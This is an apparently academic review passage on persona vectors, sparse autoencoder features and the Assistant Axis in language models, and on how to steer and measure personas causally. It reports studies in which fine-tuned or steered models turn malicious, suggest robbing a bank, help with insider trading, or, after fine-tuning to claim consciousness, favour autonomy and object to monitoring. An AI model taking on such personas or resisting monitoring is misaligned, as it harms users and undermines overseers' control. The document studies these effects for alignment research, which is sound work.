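Chen and colleagues introduced the most common recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set it out step by step. To get a vector for evil, an experimenter writes one prompt that asks for evil answers and another that asks for harmless ones, and the model answers questions under both. A second language model scores each answer for coherence and for how well it shows the intended character, and the experimenter discards answers that score too low. The experimenter then averages the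 activations at one layer over the tokens of the remaining answers. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average activation for the evil answers and h̄⁻ the average for the harmless ones. Averaging a new reply's activations in the same way gives h, and the reply's position along v is the single number ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖.

The recipe works only if the model will act out the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried it on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, there was nothing to average for that trait. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it without intervention and adding the vector raised the score by no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and rose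 by at least 10 points, and intractable if it started low and either stayed low or yielded no usable vector.

The two models differed most on 19 general traits such as humour, sarcasm and extraversion. In Qwen3-8B, 16 of these were steerable and 3 were natural. In gpt-oss-20b, 7 were steerable, 7 were natural and 4 were intractable, while evil fit none of these categories. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, so its scores for its own answers may be less reliable. All nine traits related to agentic work, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. A natural trait makes a poor persona variable because it hardly varies, and a variable that works in one model may have no counterpart in another.

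Trait directions can appear very early in a model's training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 published snapshots of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early snapshots could still steer the finished chat model. This suggests that later training adjusts how strongly a model shows these traits but does not create them, which fits the view of Marks and colleagues that chat training selects a character from an existing repertoire.

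### Sparse features

A persona vector can only describe a trait that someone specified in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started from a change in behaviour instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small dataset, using bad advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general malice emergent misalignment.

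To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the roughly 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then added each of these to the activations of the original model and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the text incoherent. Subtracting these ten features from the activations of misaligned models made them behave better. The feature with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which was active in every misaligned model they examined.

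*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened ones related to the assistant's identity. Adding a single feature to a well-behaved model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

The assistant and the villain may not be two ends of one scale. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features at the bottom of the ranking and found that many of the ones that were best at restoring good behaviour had little power to cause bad behaviour. The toxic features could do both. A single coordinate running from villain to assistant would therefore combine two sets of features with different effects.

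The way sparse features are selected can also bias a causal test. Wang and colleagues chose their ten features for how much they changed misalignment on the test questions. If an experimenter builds a persona variable from those features and measures its effect by counting misaligned answers to the same questions, the variable will look powerful partly because its features were selected for that effect. A fair test needs different questions, and preferably a different kind of effect.

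### The Assistant Axis

To map many characters at once, Lu and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they combined five prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. A judge separated answers in which the model fully became the character from those in which it still called itself an AI, and the researchers averaged each role's activations separately for the two kinds of answer. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model, since some roles produced two.

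They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. According to Beckmann and Butlin, 4 components were enough to cover 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are small numbers for spaces with thousands of dimensions, but 19 is still a lot for a causal measure, because even with only two values per coordinate there would be 524,288 possible personas.

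The first component was much the same in all three models, with fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at one end of this component and closer to the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of all fully played roles. The later components were harder to interpret and differed between models. The second ran roughly from collective characters such as "swarm" to individual ones such as "teenager" in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma.

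The axis tracks changes within conversations. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In the conversation about consciousness, Qwen's position fell as the user kept pushing and then stayed low. Keeping the position above a set level, which Lu and colleagues call capping, stopped Qwen from encouraging that user's delusion. Capping also reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts designed to make the model adopt a harmful character, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

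These results are good evidence that the axis is related to which character is speaking, but another conversation shows why position on the axis may not be enough to predict what the model does. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its position dropped, and it went along with the unethical requests. After the user asked for some ordinary explanations, the position returned to the assistant's range. The user then asked about getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in only half of the reruns. Without such role instructions, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of harmful questions. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but the earlier role still seems to have affected the reply after the coordinate had recovered. If so, the coordinate fails the closure test, because the rest of the activations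 would help to predict the model's next response.

### Regions

A direction gives a continuous scale, but people usually describe a model as speaking either as the assistant or as someone else. Beckmann and Butlin propose that this distinction corresponds to something real. In their view, a persona is a region in the space of persona vectors, defined by a range of positions along each vector. The model must tend to settle into this region and be hard to move out of it, and the region must produce coherent behaviour across unrelated topics.

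They suggest three candidates. They are most confident about the assistant, because training concentrates the model there and it takes pressure from a user to move it away. The second is the evil persona. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on extreme sports advice shifted models in highly similar directions, and a conversation that enters this region is hard to bring back. The third is the character that says it is conscious. In one study they cite, after a model was fine-tuned on just 600 short answers claiming to be conscious, its outputs also favored autonomy and objected to monitoring.

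The evidence supports the idea that some characters are easy to reach and hard to leave, but the evidence for boundaries between them is weaker. Qwen's gradual slide along the Assistant Axis could also happen on a smooth continuum, so it doesn't show whether boundaries exist. A better test would start many conversations at intermediate positions and follow them for several turns. If the characters occupy distinct regions, most of the conversations should end up in one of those regions, with few left in between.

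### From directions to variables

All these maps lead to one of a few kinds of variable, and each kind loses different information.

| Variable | How to compute it | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | Position along a persona vector or the Assistant Axis, averaged over a reply | Which of several equally distant characters is speaking, and changes within the reply |
| Feature strength | Activity of one sparse feature | Traits that nobody selected for, and anything the dictionary fails to capture |
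| Short vector | Positions along several directions | Variation outside those directions |
| Region label | Cut-offs on one or more coordinates | Differences of degree within a region |
| Dominant label | The persona vector with the highest position | Strength, and mixtures of characters |

A continuous variable also has to be divided into bins before anyone can calculate EI or CP in the form used so far.

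A coarse-graining is meant to discard information. The components that Lu and colleagues found account for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations in ordinary chat replies. They think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the reply. Discarding it is a problem only if it helps to predict the next persona.

Adding coordinates doesn't necessarily add much information. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) built vectors for eight styles of reasoning, such as planner and verifier. (These are too narrow to be personas in the strict sense.) They tracked a model's position along each vector at every token and labelled the token with the style whose vector had the highest value. The eight vectors overlapped so much that they behaved like two to four independent directions. Some labels of a persona variable could likewise be nearly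 redundant, yet they would still increase the number of states and therefore the divisor in CP.

Cut-offs need even more care. For capping, Lu and colleagues chose a limit close to the average position of the assistant's replies. This works well for keeping a model in character, but it would be a bad boundary for the label "assistant" because roughly half of ordinary assistant replies would fall on the wrong side. In the toy conversation with two personas of four states each, if a cut-off puts two of the assistant's states in the other group and we set both labels equally often, CP falls from 0.531 to 0.061.

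### Is the map unique?

Suppose two laboratories extract politeness vectors from the same model in different ways. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot show which vector is the right one. When an experimenter adds a small multiple α of a vector v to the activations, the change in the scores for the next token is approximately αJv. Here J is a matrix that lists how sensitive each score is to each activation. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

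J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v therefore gives a vector with the same effect as v. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of J. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite earlier work suggesting that large networks often have one.

The algebra is correct, but it covers only one prompt and the next token. J is different for each prompt, so a vector that never has any effect must be in the null space of every prompt's J, which is a much stricter condition. An edit to the activations can also change the keys and values in higher layers, which later tokens read from the cache, so a direction that doesn't affect the next token could still affect later ones.

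Their experiments covered five traits in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. In a test with 50 random vectors, most traits stayed below 0.2, but sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama scored between 0.24 and 0.29.

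These small differences are unsurprising, because v + v⊥ still contains all of v. If v has a length of 5, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to it produces a vector whose cosine with v is 0.98, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The experiment shows that steering still works with some random noise added. To show that different directions have the same effect, one would have to replace v with a different direction and test whether steering still works.

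Venkatesh and Kurapath come closer to this in another experiment, which compared the usual contrastive vector with the first principal component of the activations from the same prompts. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet no value of d was above 0.27. But two vectors can also seem equivalent because neither has much effect. Suppose one raises a politeness score by 0.02 and the other by 0.01, while scores typically vary by 0.1 between prompts. Then d is 0.1, and the two count as equivalent even though one has twice the effect of the other. Before comparing two vectors with each other, researchers should compare each one with no steering and with its own negative, which should make replies less polite if the vector makes them more polite.

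Work on pretraining provides better evidence that different vectors can have similar effects. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the earliest usable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but still steered the finished model towards the same trait. A cosine of 0.3 is far from random, since two random directions in 4,000 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The early vectors may therefore work because of the part they share with the final ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that different ways of eliciting a trait all gave effective vectors, but brought out different sides of it.

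For a persona variable, the more serious problem is that two vectors can steer in the same way and still give different readings. Suppose that adding v or v + v₀ changes the next-token scores equally. Take two activation states h for which ⟨h, v⟩ is 4, while ⟨h, v₀⟩ is 3 for one and −3 for the other. Then ⟨h, v + v₀⟩ is 7 for the first state and 1 for the second. With a cut-off at 5, v puts both states in the same persona, but v + v₀ puts them in different ones. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector measures the persona correctly. An experimenter should extract the vector in several ways, check how often the resulting labels agree on the same replies, and report the causal score for each version.

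### Maps that fit anything

A map can also be too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if there are no limits on the map, almost any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that activations at every layer identify the input, which Nikolaou and colleagues have shown for language models, and that each layer can produce every possible output. A powerful enough map can then recover the input from the activations and replace them with ones that give the required answer.

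Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. They trained maps from the activations to this variable and tested them by copying its value from one run into another. With a flexible map, the algorithm appeared to fit perfectly even in untrained networks with random weights. With a linear map, the fit improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

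The flexible map passed on new sentences when their names had appeared in training, but failed when the names were new. So holding back some of the data at random isn't enough.

The same mistake can happen with a persona variable. Suppose an experimenter saves 1,000 transcripts and continues each one once. Whether a reply is in the assistant's character is pure chance, and exactly half of the replies happen to be. Since each transcript has its own activations, a flexible map can label every transcript with the character of the reply that followed it. The labels then carry 1 bit of information about the replies, the maximum for two characters. If the experimenter continues the same transcripts again, the labels carry no information about the new replies, apart from sampling error.

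Simple maps are the first safeguard, but they aren't enough. A flat boundary can almost always divide 100 points in a 5,000-dimensional space in any way one likes, so even a linear classifier can reproduce arbitrary labels for 100 replies. The experimenter therefore also has to fix the map before measuring any effects, including the layer, the direction, the cut-offs and the rule for averaging over tokens. Choosing any of these because it gives a high causal score would amount to labelling transcripts by their outcome.

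The experimenter should then test the fixed map on new prompts that differ in kind from the old ones. If the vector came from short questions with system prompts, the test should include long conversations, other topics and personas that emerged without any instruction. It should also include random vectors as a control. Herrmann and colleagues used positions along eight reasoning vectors to predict whether a model would answer correctly, but the predictions were not clearly better than those from random vectors. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like evidence that the reasoning styles mattered.

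Using only linear maps may miss information that the model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy. A reasonable compromise is to start with a linear map and accept a more flexible one only if it does better on the new kinds of prompts.

### The actor and the villain

The hardest case for any of these maps is an assistant playing a villain. It may produce the same words as a model that has taken on a villain's dispositions, but it should behave differently once the scene is over. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which researchers had induced the character more deeply does not. On their definition, the first is the assistant persona in a shallow role.

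A model's text sometimes reveals that it is playing a character. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play characters ranging from moral paragons to villains. The models were less convincing the less moral the character was, and those with strong safety training did especially badly. But a persona variable that relies on unconvincing role-play would fail on a model that plays its characters well.

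Activations are more likely to distinguish the two. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes, which are linear classifiers trained to separate true from false statements by their activations. They set the scale so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They then had models play historical figures and tested false claims those figures would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible ether.

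After fine-tuning on 300 answers in each figure's voice, Llama 3.3 70B claimed to be that figure 98% of the time. But the truth scores of the figure's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, and the model defended such claims only 14% of the time when challenged. In an emergently misaligned version of Llama, the truth scores of false claims about historical evil rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time, though only 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. Someone who read only the replies could easily have thought the first model had changed more.

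A more intensive method of character training gave an intermediate result. It raised truth scores by 0.12, and the model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, so the difference between a role and a persona may be one of degree. Ordinary role-play also had some effect, since the probe consistently gave higher scores to false claims the character would have believed than to ones the character would have rejected.

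This is encouraging for attempts to tell roles from personas, but it doesn't compare the two directly. The role-playing models played historical figures, while the misaligned models were tested on different statements and had different weights. Fine-tuning had also rotated the truth direction, leaving a cosine of about 0.58 between the old and new probes, so the main comparison used a new probe for each fine-tuned model. The shift was at least as large with the old probe, but we can't assume that a persona map will generally remain valid after fine-tuning.

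A cleaner comparison would use a single set of weights. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which conversations containing risky financial advice or facts about Hitler pushed an ordinary chat model into the evil persona without any fine-tuning. An experimenter could compare these conversations with ones in which the same model plays a villain on request. Both sets should include ordinary tasks, so that the map can't rely on villainous vocabulary. A good map would assign the requested role-play to the assistant persona.

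The standard persona vector may well fail this test. Its evil examples come from a model that was told to be evil, so they may be mostly acting. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen and colleagues found such vectors also predict the personality changes caused by fine-tuning, so the direction seems to respond to both acted and adopted traits. A variable with two coordinates might do better, such as position on the evil vector and a truth probe's score for a fixed set of false claims. The experimenter would check this variable against how the model responds to unrelated requests after the scene ends, and would use different requests to measure causal information.

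A map can give badly wrong predictions if it confuses acting a villain with taking on a villain's dispositions. Suppose the model returns to the assistant's character in the next reply with probability 0.95 in the first case but only 0.1 in the second. If the map labels both "villain" and the experimenter sets them equally often, the higher-level table gives a probability of 0.525, which is off by 0.425 in each case.

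## Setting the persona by intervention

Suppose a map from activations to personas uses the label "villain" both for a model acting the part and for a model that is truly villainous. The instruction "set the persona to villain" is then incomplete, since the result depends on which of the two the experimenter produces. A better map reduces this problem but can't remove it, because any map assigns a vast number of activation states to each persona and the experimenter has to pick one.

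### Drawing a realiser

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) defines do(C = c), for a higher-level cause C, as setting the lower-level variable to some value that maps to c. It doesn't matter which value, because the paper groups lower-level states only if they have the same effect. Researchers build persona maps from differences in activations, which doesn't guarantee that activations mapped to the same persona have the same effect. Setting a persona can therefore be ambiguous, just as setting total cholesterol is ambiguous when the amounts of LDL and HDL aren't specified.

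The definition of an intervention on a persona therefore has to include a rule for picking the realiser. Let q(c|p) be the probability that the experimenter picks realiser c when setting the persona to p. The probability of an effect e is then

P(e | do(p)) = Σ q(c|p) × P(e | do(c))

where the sum runs over all realisers of p. Hoel also describes a higher-level intervention as an average over a set of lower-level ones. The weights in that average are a choice, and they can decide the result.

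Suppose a map has two values, "assistant" and "other", and either an angel or a demon can realise "other". Lu and colleagues found the angel and the demon at a similar distance from the assistant. Suppose also that the assistant and the angel each comply with a harmful request with probability 0.02, and the demon with probability 0.62. The experimenter sets the two personas equally often.

| Share of demons in "other" | Compliance after do(other) | Information about compliance, bits |
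|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.015 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.135 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.303 |
| 100% | 0.62 | 0.355 |

The network and the map are the same in every row. Yet if one laboratory used 10% demons and another used 90%, their estimates of how much causal information the persona carries would differ by a factor of twenty.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with interventions such as "improve mental health", which could take many forms. *Mediation effects that emulate a target randomised trial* (2019) treats such an intervention as a random draw from a distribution chosen to reflect what a realistic programme might achieve. It ranks the resulting evidence below evidence from well-defined interventions. For personas, a reasonable default is to draw each realiser as often as it occurs in ordinary conversations with that persona, since a uniform draw would depend on how finely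 the experimenter divides the activations. The experimenter can still set each persona equally often.

*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out another ambiguity. An experimenter can fix every component of a total, which cuts the components off from their usual causes, or can set only the total to the right value. In a language model, fixing every component means loading a complete saved state, which also replaces the topic and everything the user has said. Setting only the total means moving the activations just far enough to change the persona, while the rest still depends on the current conversation. Someone who asks whether the change of character caused Qwen's later replies probably means the second kind of intervention.

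### Four ways to set a persona

| Intervention | What else it changes | Main confound | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text, and every activation computed from it | The instruction or its topic affects replies directly | Delete the instruction after the first reply |
| Adding a vector | Anything else that lies along the vector | Activations the network never produces | Compare with natural activations and a control vector |
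| Holding a coordinate within a range | Some conversations much more than others | Later layers undo the change | Read the coordinate after the last edited layer |
| Editing the cache | What later tokens retrieve from earlier ones | Stored activations no longer fit the text | Make an equally large edit in another direction |

The advantage of a system prompt is that the network computes all its activations from text in the normal way. But the prompt can change more than the persona. For example, a prompt to play a pirate also brings in ships and slang. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) discusses this problem for models instructed to be civil. The same instruction can produce messages that differ in emotional intensity and draw different responses from people, so a positive effect doesn't show that civility caused it.

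Prompts can also fail to set the persona. When Lu and colleagues asked models to be a lawyer or a debugger, the models typically took on the role but still called themselves language models. The experimenter should measure the persona after the prompt, try several wordings, and send the same user messages to every persona. To test for a direct effect of the instruction, the experimenter can let the model reply once in character, delete the instruction from the transcript, rebuild the cache, and send the next request. If the character disappears in the next reply, the instruction was sustaining it.

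Adding a vector leaves the text unchanged, but the resulting persona depends on the model and the steering strength. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a debugger and asked for its name. Without steering, it gave its real name. When they steered it away from the assistant, it became Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and said it prayed to the god of the code. Among the other models, Llama took on human and nonhuman characters about equally often, while Gemma took on nonhuman ones more often.

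### Activations the network never produces

Strong steering can also produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Four activations feed three units, and the network answers A if any unit switches on. Each of the two natural A states switches on unit 1 or unit 2, and the two natural B states switch on no units. Adding the average difference between A and B to each B state makes the network answer A. But for one of the B states, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is off in every natural state. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count both as successes, although the unit 3 case is no evidence of how the network normally arrives at A.

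Persona vectors are average differences too, so they carry the same risk. In the example, the midpoint between the two natural A states doesn't switch on any unit, so even an average of natural states can behave unlike all of them. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention moved the activations of trained networks away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if nothing later in the network responds to it. But an intervention can look harmless in one context and change behaviour in another, so they recommend reporting how far it moved the activations and testing it in varied contexts.

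*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, offers one way to measure how far an edited activation lies from natural ones. It fits a normal distribution to natural activations and flags an edited activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which counts standard deviations and allows for correlations between coordinates, exceeds 2. For whole activation vectors the threshold would have to be much higher, because a typical sample from a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions has a Mahalanobis distance of about 64. A sensible threshold would be based on natural activations held out of the fit.

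The right intervention strength may differ from one activation to the next. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied how a few layers at a time stretch or compress the space of activations. They found that natural activations lay in basins, regions where the layers draw nearby states together. Refusing and complying had separate basins along a direction related to refusal. When they pushed a single token's activation into the refusal basin, Llama 3 8B refused to explain why the sky is blue, and the activations of the tokens that followed also landed in that basin.

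They then steered English text towards Chinese, choosing for each activation the strength that would move it to the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On a new set of texts, 6.6% of the output was non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. Nobody has shown that personas have basins like these, but an experimenter can still choose strengths that bring each activation into the range found in the target persona's natural replies.

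A control vector helps separate the persona's effect from the effect any disturbance would have. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built demanding controls by averaging 30 differences between randomly paired activations. Such a vector has the same statistical make-up as a persona vector, but the differences averaged into it share no meaning. If it changes behaviour as much as the persona vector does, the persona explains little of the result.

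### Changes that the network undoes

The same study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that changes to an early layer had little effect on late layers until the changes passed a certain size. A persona vector that is too weak may therefore have no effect even if the persona matters a great deal, so an experimenter should test a range of strengths before reporting a null result.

Later layers can also partly cancel an intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer almost completely reversed the contribution along some directions and reinforced it along others. It is an open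 question whether persona vectors would be reversed or reinforced.

This may be one reason why Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. To check for compensation, an experimenter can record the persona coordinate after the last edited layer, with and without the cap, and see how much of the difference survives to the end of the network. (This checks the intervention and doesn't measure its effect.)

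Capping changes only the conversations that go out of range, so its average effect depends on how many do. A minimum can hold the model in only one of the two personas being compared, so the experimenter also needs a maximum to hold it in the other. The experimenter can check the software by capping a conversation that never leaves the range, which should leave the replies unchanged.

Models can also compensate for steering in the text they write. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant subjects while the models answered ordinary questions. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability and steered towards body positions, it began with standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sensible explanation. It recovered in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 replies, and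 four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. No such restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering.

These were changes of subject, and a model may not resist a change of character in the same way. Still, a persona experiment should score the beginning and end of a reply separately. If the model returns to the assistant's character halfway through, an average over the whole reply will understate the new persona's effect while it lasts.

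### Editing what the model remembers

Beckmann and Butlin's cache-editing experiment changes the persona at earlier points in the conversation without editing the current computation. They loaded the conversation about consciousness into Qwen 3 32B and shifted the stored keys and values towards the assistant by about 15%, only at layers 32 to 47 and only for tokens the model had written. They left the transcript unchanged.

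They then asked "who are you?" ten times. Every time, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one called itself a language model. They also asked 12 questions about experience, the morality of AI, and safety, and sampled ten answers to each. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the character that says it is conscious). The average fell from 5.5 to 2.1 with the edit.

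Since the words were identical in both conditions, the result is good evidence that stored activations helped determine which character replied in this conversation. The edited model called itself a language model all ten times, which would have had a probability below 5% if its true rate of doing so were under 74%.

But all the samples came from one conversation with one model, so they are weak evidence of how often the edit would work elsewhere. The remaining score of 2.1 may mean that the text or the unedited layers also sustained the character, or that the edit was too weak.

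The edit may have changed the model's self-description by storing little more than the fact that the speaker is a language model. The default replies used to compute the Assistant Axis include answers to prompts such as "You are a large language model", while the role-play never mentions being an AI. The results on the 12 other questions make this explanation less likely, but many of those questions also concern AI. A stronger test would measure something unrelated to AI, such as how the model shares money. It would also include equally large edits in random directions, and a run in which the experimenter rebuilds the cache from the transcript. Rebuilding the cache should bring back the "ghost in the machine".

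### When the effect is a choice

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then added multiples of the vector at layer 20 while the model played economic games. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when they added three times the vector.

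This experiment tests a single trait, altruism, rather than a whole persona, but its outcome, a sum of money, is well suited to a whole-persona test. The sum has a limited number of possible values, and a program can read it from the reply if the model has to answer in a fixed format. (Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini to extract the amounts, but the task doesn't require a model.) The outcome is also defined independently of the vector that set the trait.

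The study also shows how judge models can mislead. In a game about making amends for a past loss, the strongest steering tripled altruism ratings compared with no steering, but raised the amount offered by only half. With a forgiveness vector, the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. In a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, more steering made the model's replies sound more forgiving, but it sent less money and talked about rebuilding confidence through small, careful steps. Judge ratings could therefore make a persona variable appear to have a strong effect on behaviour when it mostly affects tone.

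Steering away from altruism worked badly. Subtracting the altruism vector made the model slightly more selfish at first, but subtracting more than twice the vector made it offer more money again in two of the games. Prompts that encouraged selfishness also barely changed the model's position on the altruism vector. Selfishness may have its own direction, in which case the two ends of one persona vector don't correspond to opposite personas. At the highest steering strengths, the model also switched between English and Chinese and its choices stopped matching its stated reasons, so results in that range reflect a disrupted network more than altruism.

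### Setting the lower level

A comparison between levels also needs interventions on activations. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) applied Hoel's rule, which is to try all states equally often, to neural networks. They divided each unit's range into bins, set all the units of a layer to independent random values and measured how much information reached the next layer. They wanted a measure that didn't depend on any particular dataset. Their networks had at most 25 units in a layer, but they still used ten million random samples for each measurement.

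If each of a layer's 5,000 numbers is sorted into one of eight bins, the layer has about 10⁴⁵¹⁵ possible states, and almost none of them could arise from text. Random states would also hardly vary in persona, because in so many dimensions nearly all of them would be close to zero on the Assistant Axis, and most maps would give them the same label.

The network also handles random states differently from natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues compared natural activations with synthetic ones, including samples from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. At many layers, they could separate the two kinds well with a simple measure of how much the next layers lengthened a vector. At the best layer, the measure's accuracy score was between 0.965 and 0.997 depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The samples from the normal distribution would pass a test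 based on Mahalanobis distance, so passing that test is necessary but not sufficient for a state to count as natural. The layers also kept pairs of natural activations apart, whereas synthetic ones generally shared a basin. A lower level tested with noise may therefore appear to have many states with the same effect, which would lower its score and make the persona look better by comparison.

Natural activations avoid this problem, but they again follow an observed distribution, in which the assistant persona dominates. The experimenter can correct for this by collecting natural activations for each persona and sampling the personas equally often.

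| How the experimenter sets the activations | What it does to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Independent noise on every activation | Probably lowers the lower level's score and so favours the persona |
| Random states with natural means and covariances | Reduces this bias but doesn't remove it |
| Small changes to natural states | The network absorbs many of them, so exact states look unimportant |
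| Natural states as often as they occur | Realistic, but the persona hardly varies |
| Natural states, with personas equally often | Realistic and matched, so the persona can't gain in bits |

The last option is the fairest main test, and the persona can still gain in CP under it. If a laboratory also reports results with noise, it should show how much of any gain disappears when it switches from noise to natural states.

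An intervention has to keep natural states whole, because combining coordinates from two of them can produce an unnatural state. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen for nearly any shape of natural distribution. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The safest lower-level intervention is to load the complete cache of a saved conversation, which in practice means choosing among transcripts. The transcripts should cover the same topics for each persona. Otherwise, a difference between philosophy and coding could be mistaken for a difference between personas.

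### Testing the realisers and the rest of the state

An experimenter who can set a persona in several ways can test whether the choice of method affects the model's behaviour. They might bring the model to the same persona value in separate runs, using a prompt, a steering vector or a long conversation, then send the same requests in each run and compare the replies. The requests should cover several kinds of behaviour, since the model may describe itself the same way under two methods but respond differently when asked to help with a crime.

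When the angel and the demon each make up half of "other", the persona carries 0.135 bits about compliance. Knowing the exact realiser adds 0.177 bits, more than the persona itself carries, so the map should separate the angel from the demon. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* would separate them automatically, but it requires realisers of the same persona to have identical effects. That is too strict for a language model, where almost any change in the text slightly changes the probabilities. A persona test needs a tolerance for small differences, which the experimenter sets in advance.

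If the realisers give different results, the experimenter can check whether the problem lies in the persona or the method by first comparing two natural routes, such as different conversations that lead to the same character. If those give the same results and only the steered version differs, the steering has probably changed something else. If the natural routes also give different results, the map assigns the same label to different characters.

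A persona can pass this test and still leave out a cause that all the chosen realisers share. The faithfulness test, which disturbs what the map leaves out, can reveal such a cause. For a language model, natural replacements are safer than random noise. For example, suppose a system prompt told the model to play a demon, and the model has already replied in character. The experimenter replaces the stored keys and values for the instruction with those of a neutral instruction of the same length, but keeps the stored activations for the model's own replies. The model then has the same past persona activations but can no longer access the instruction directly.

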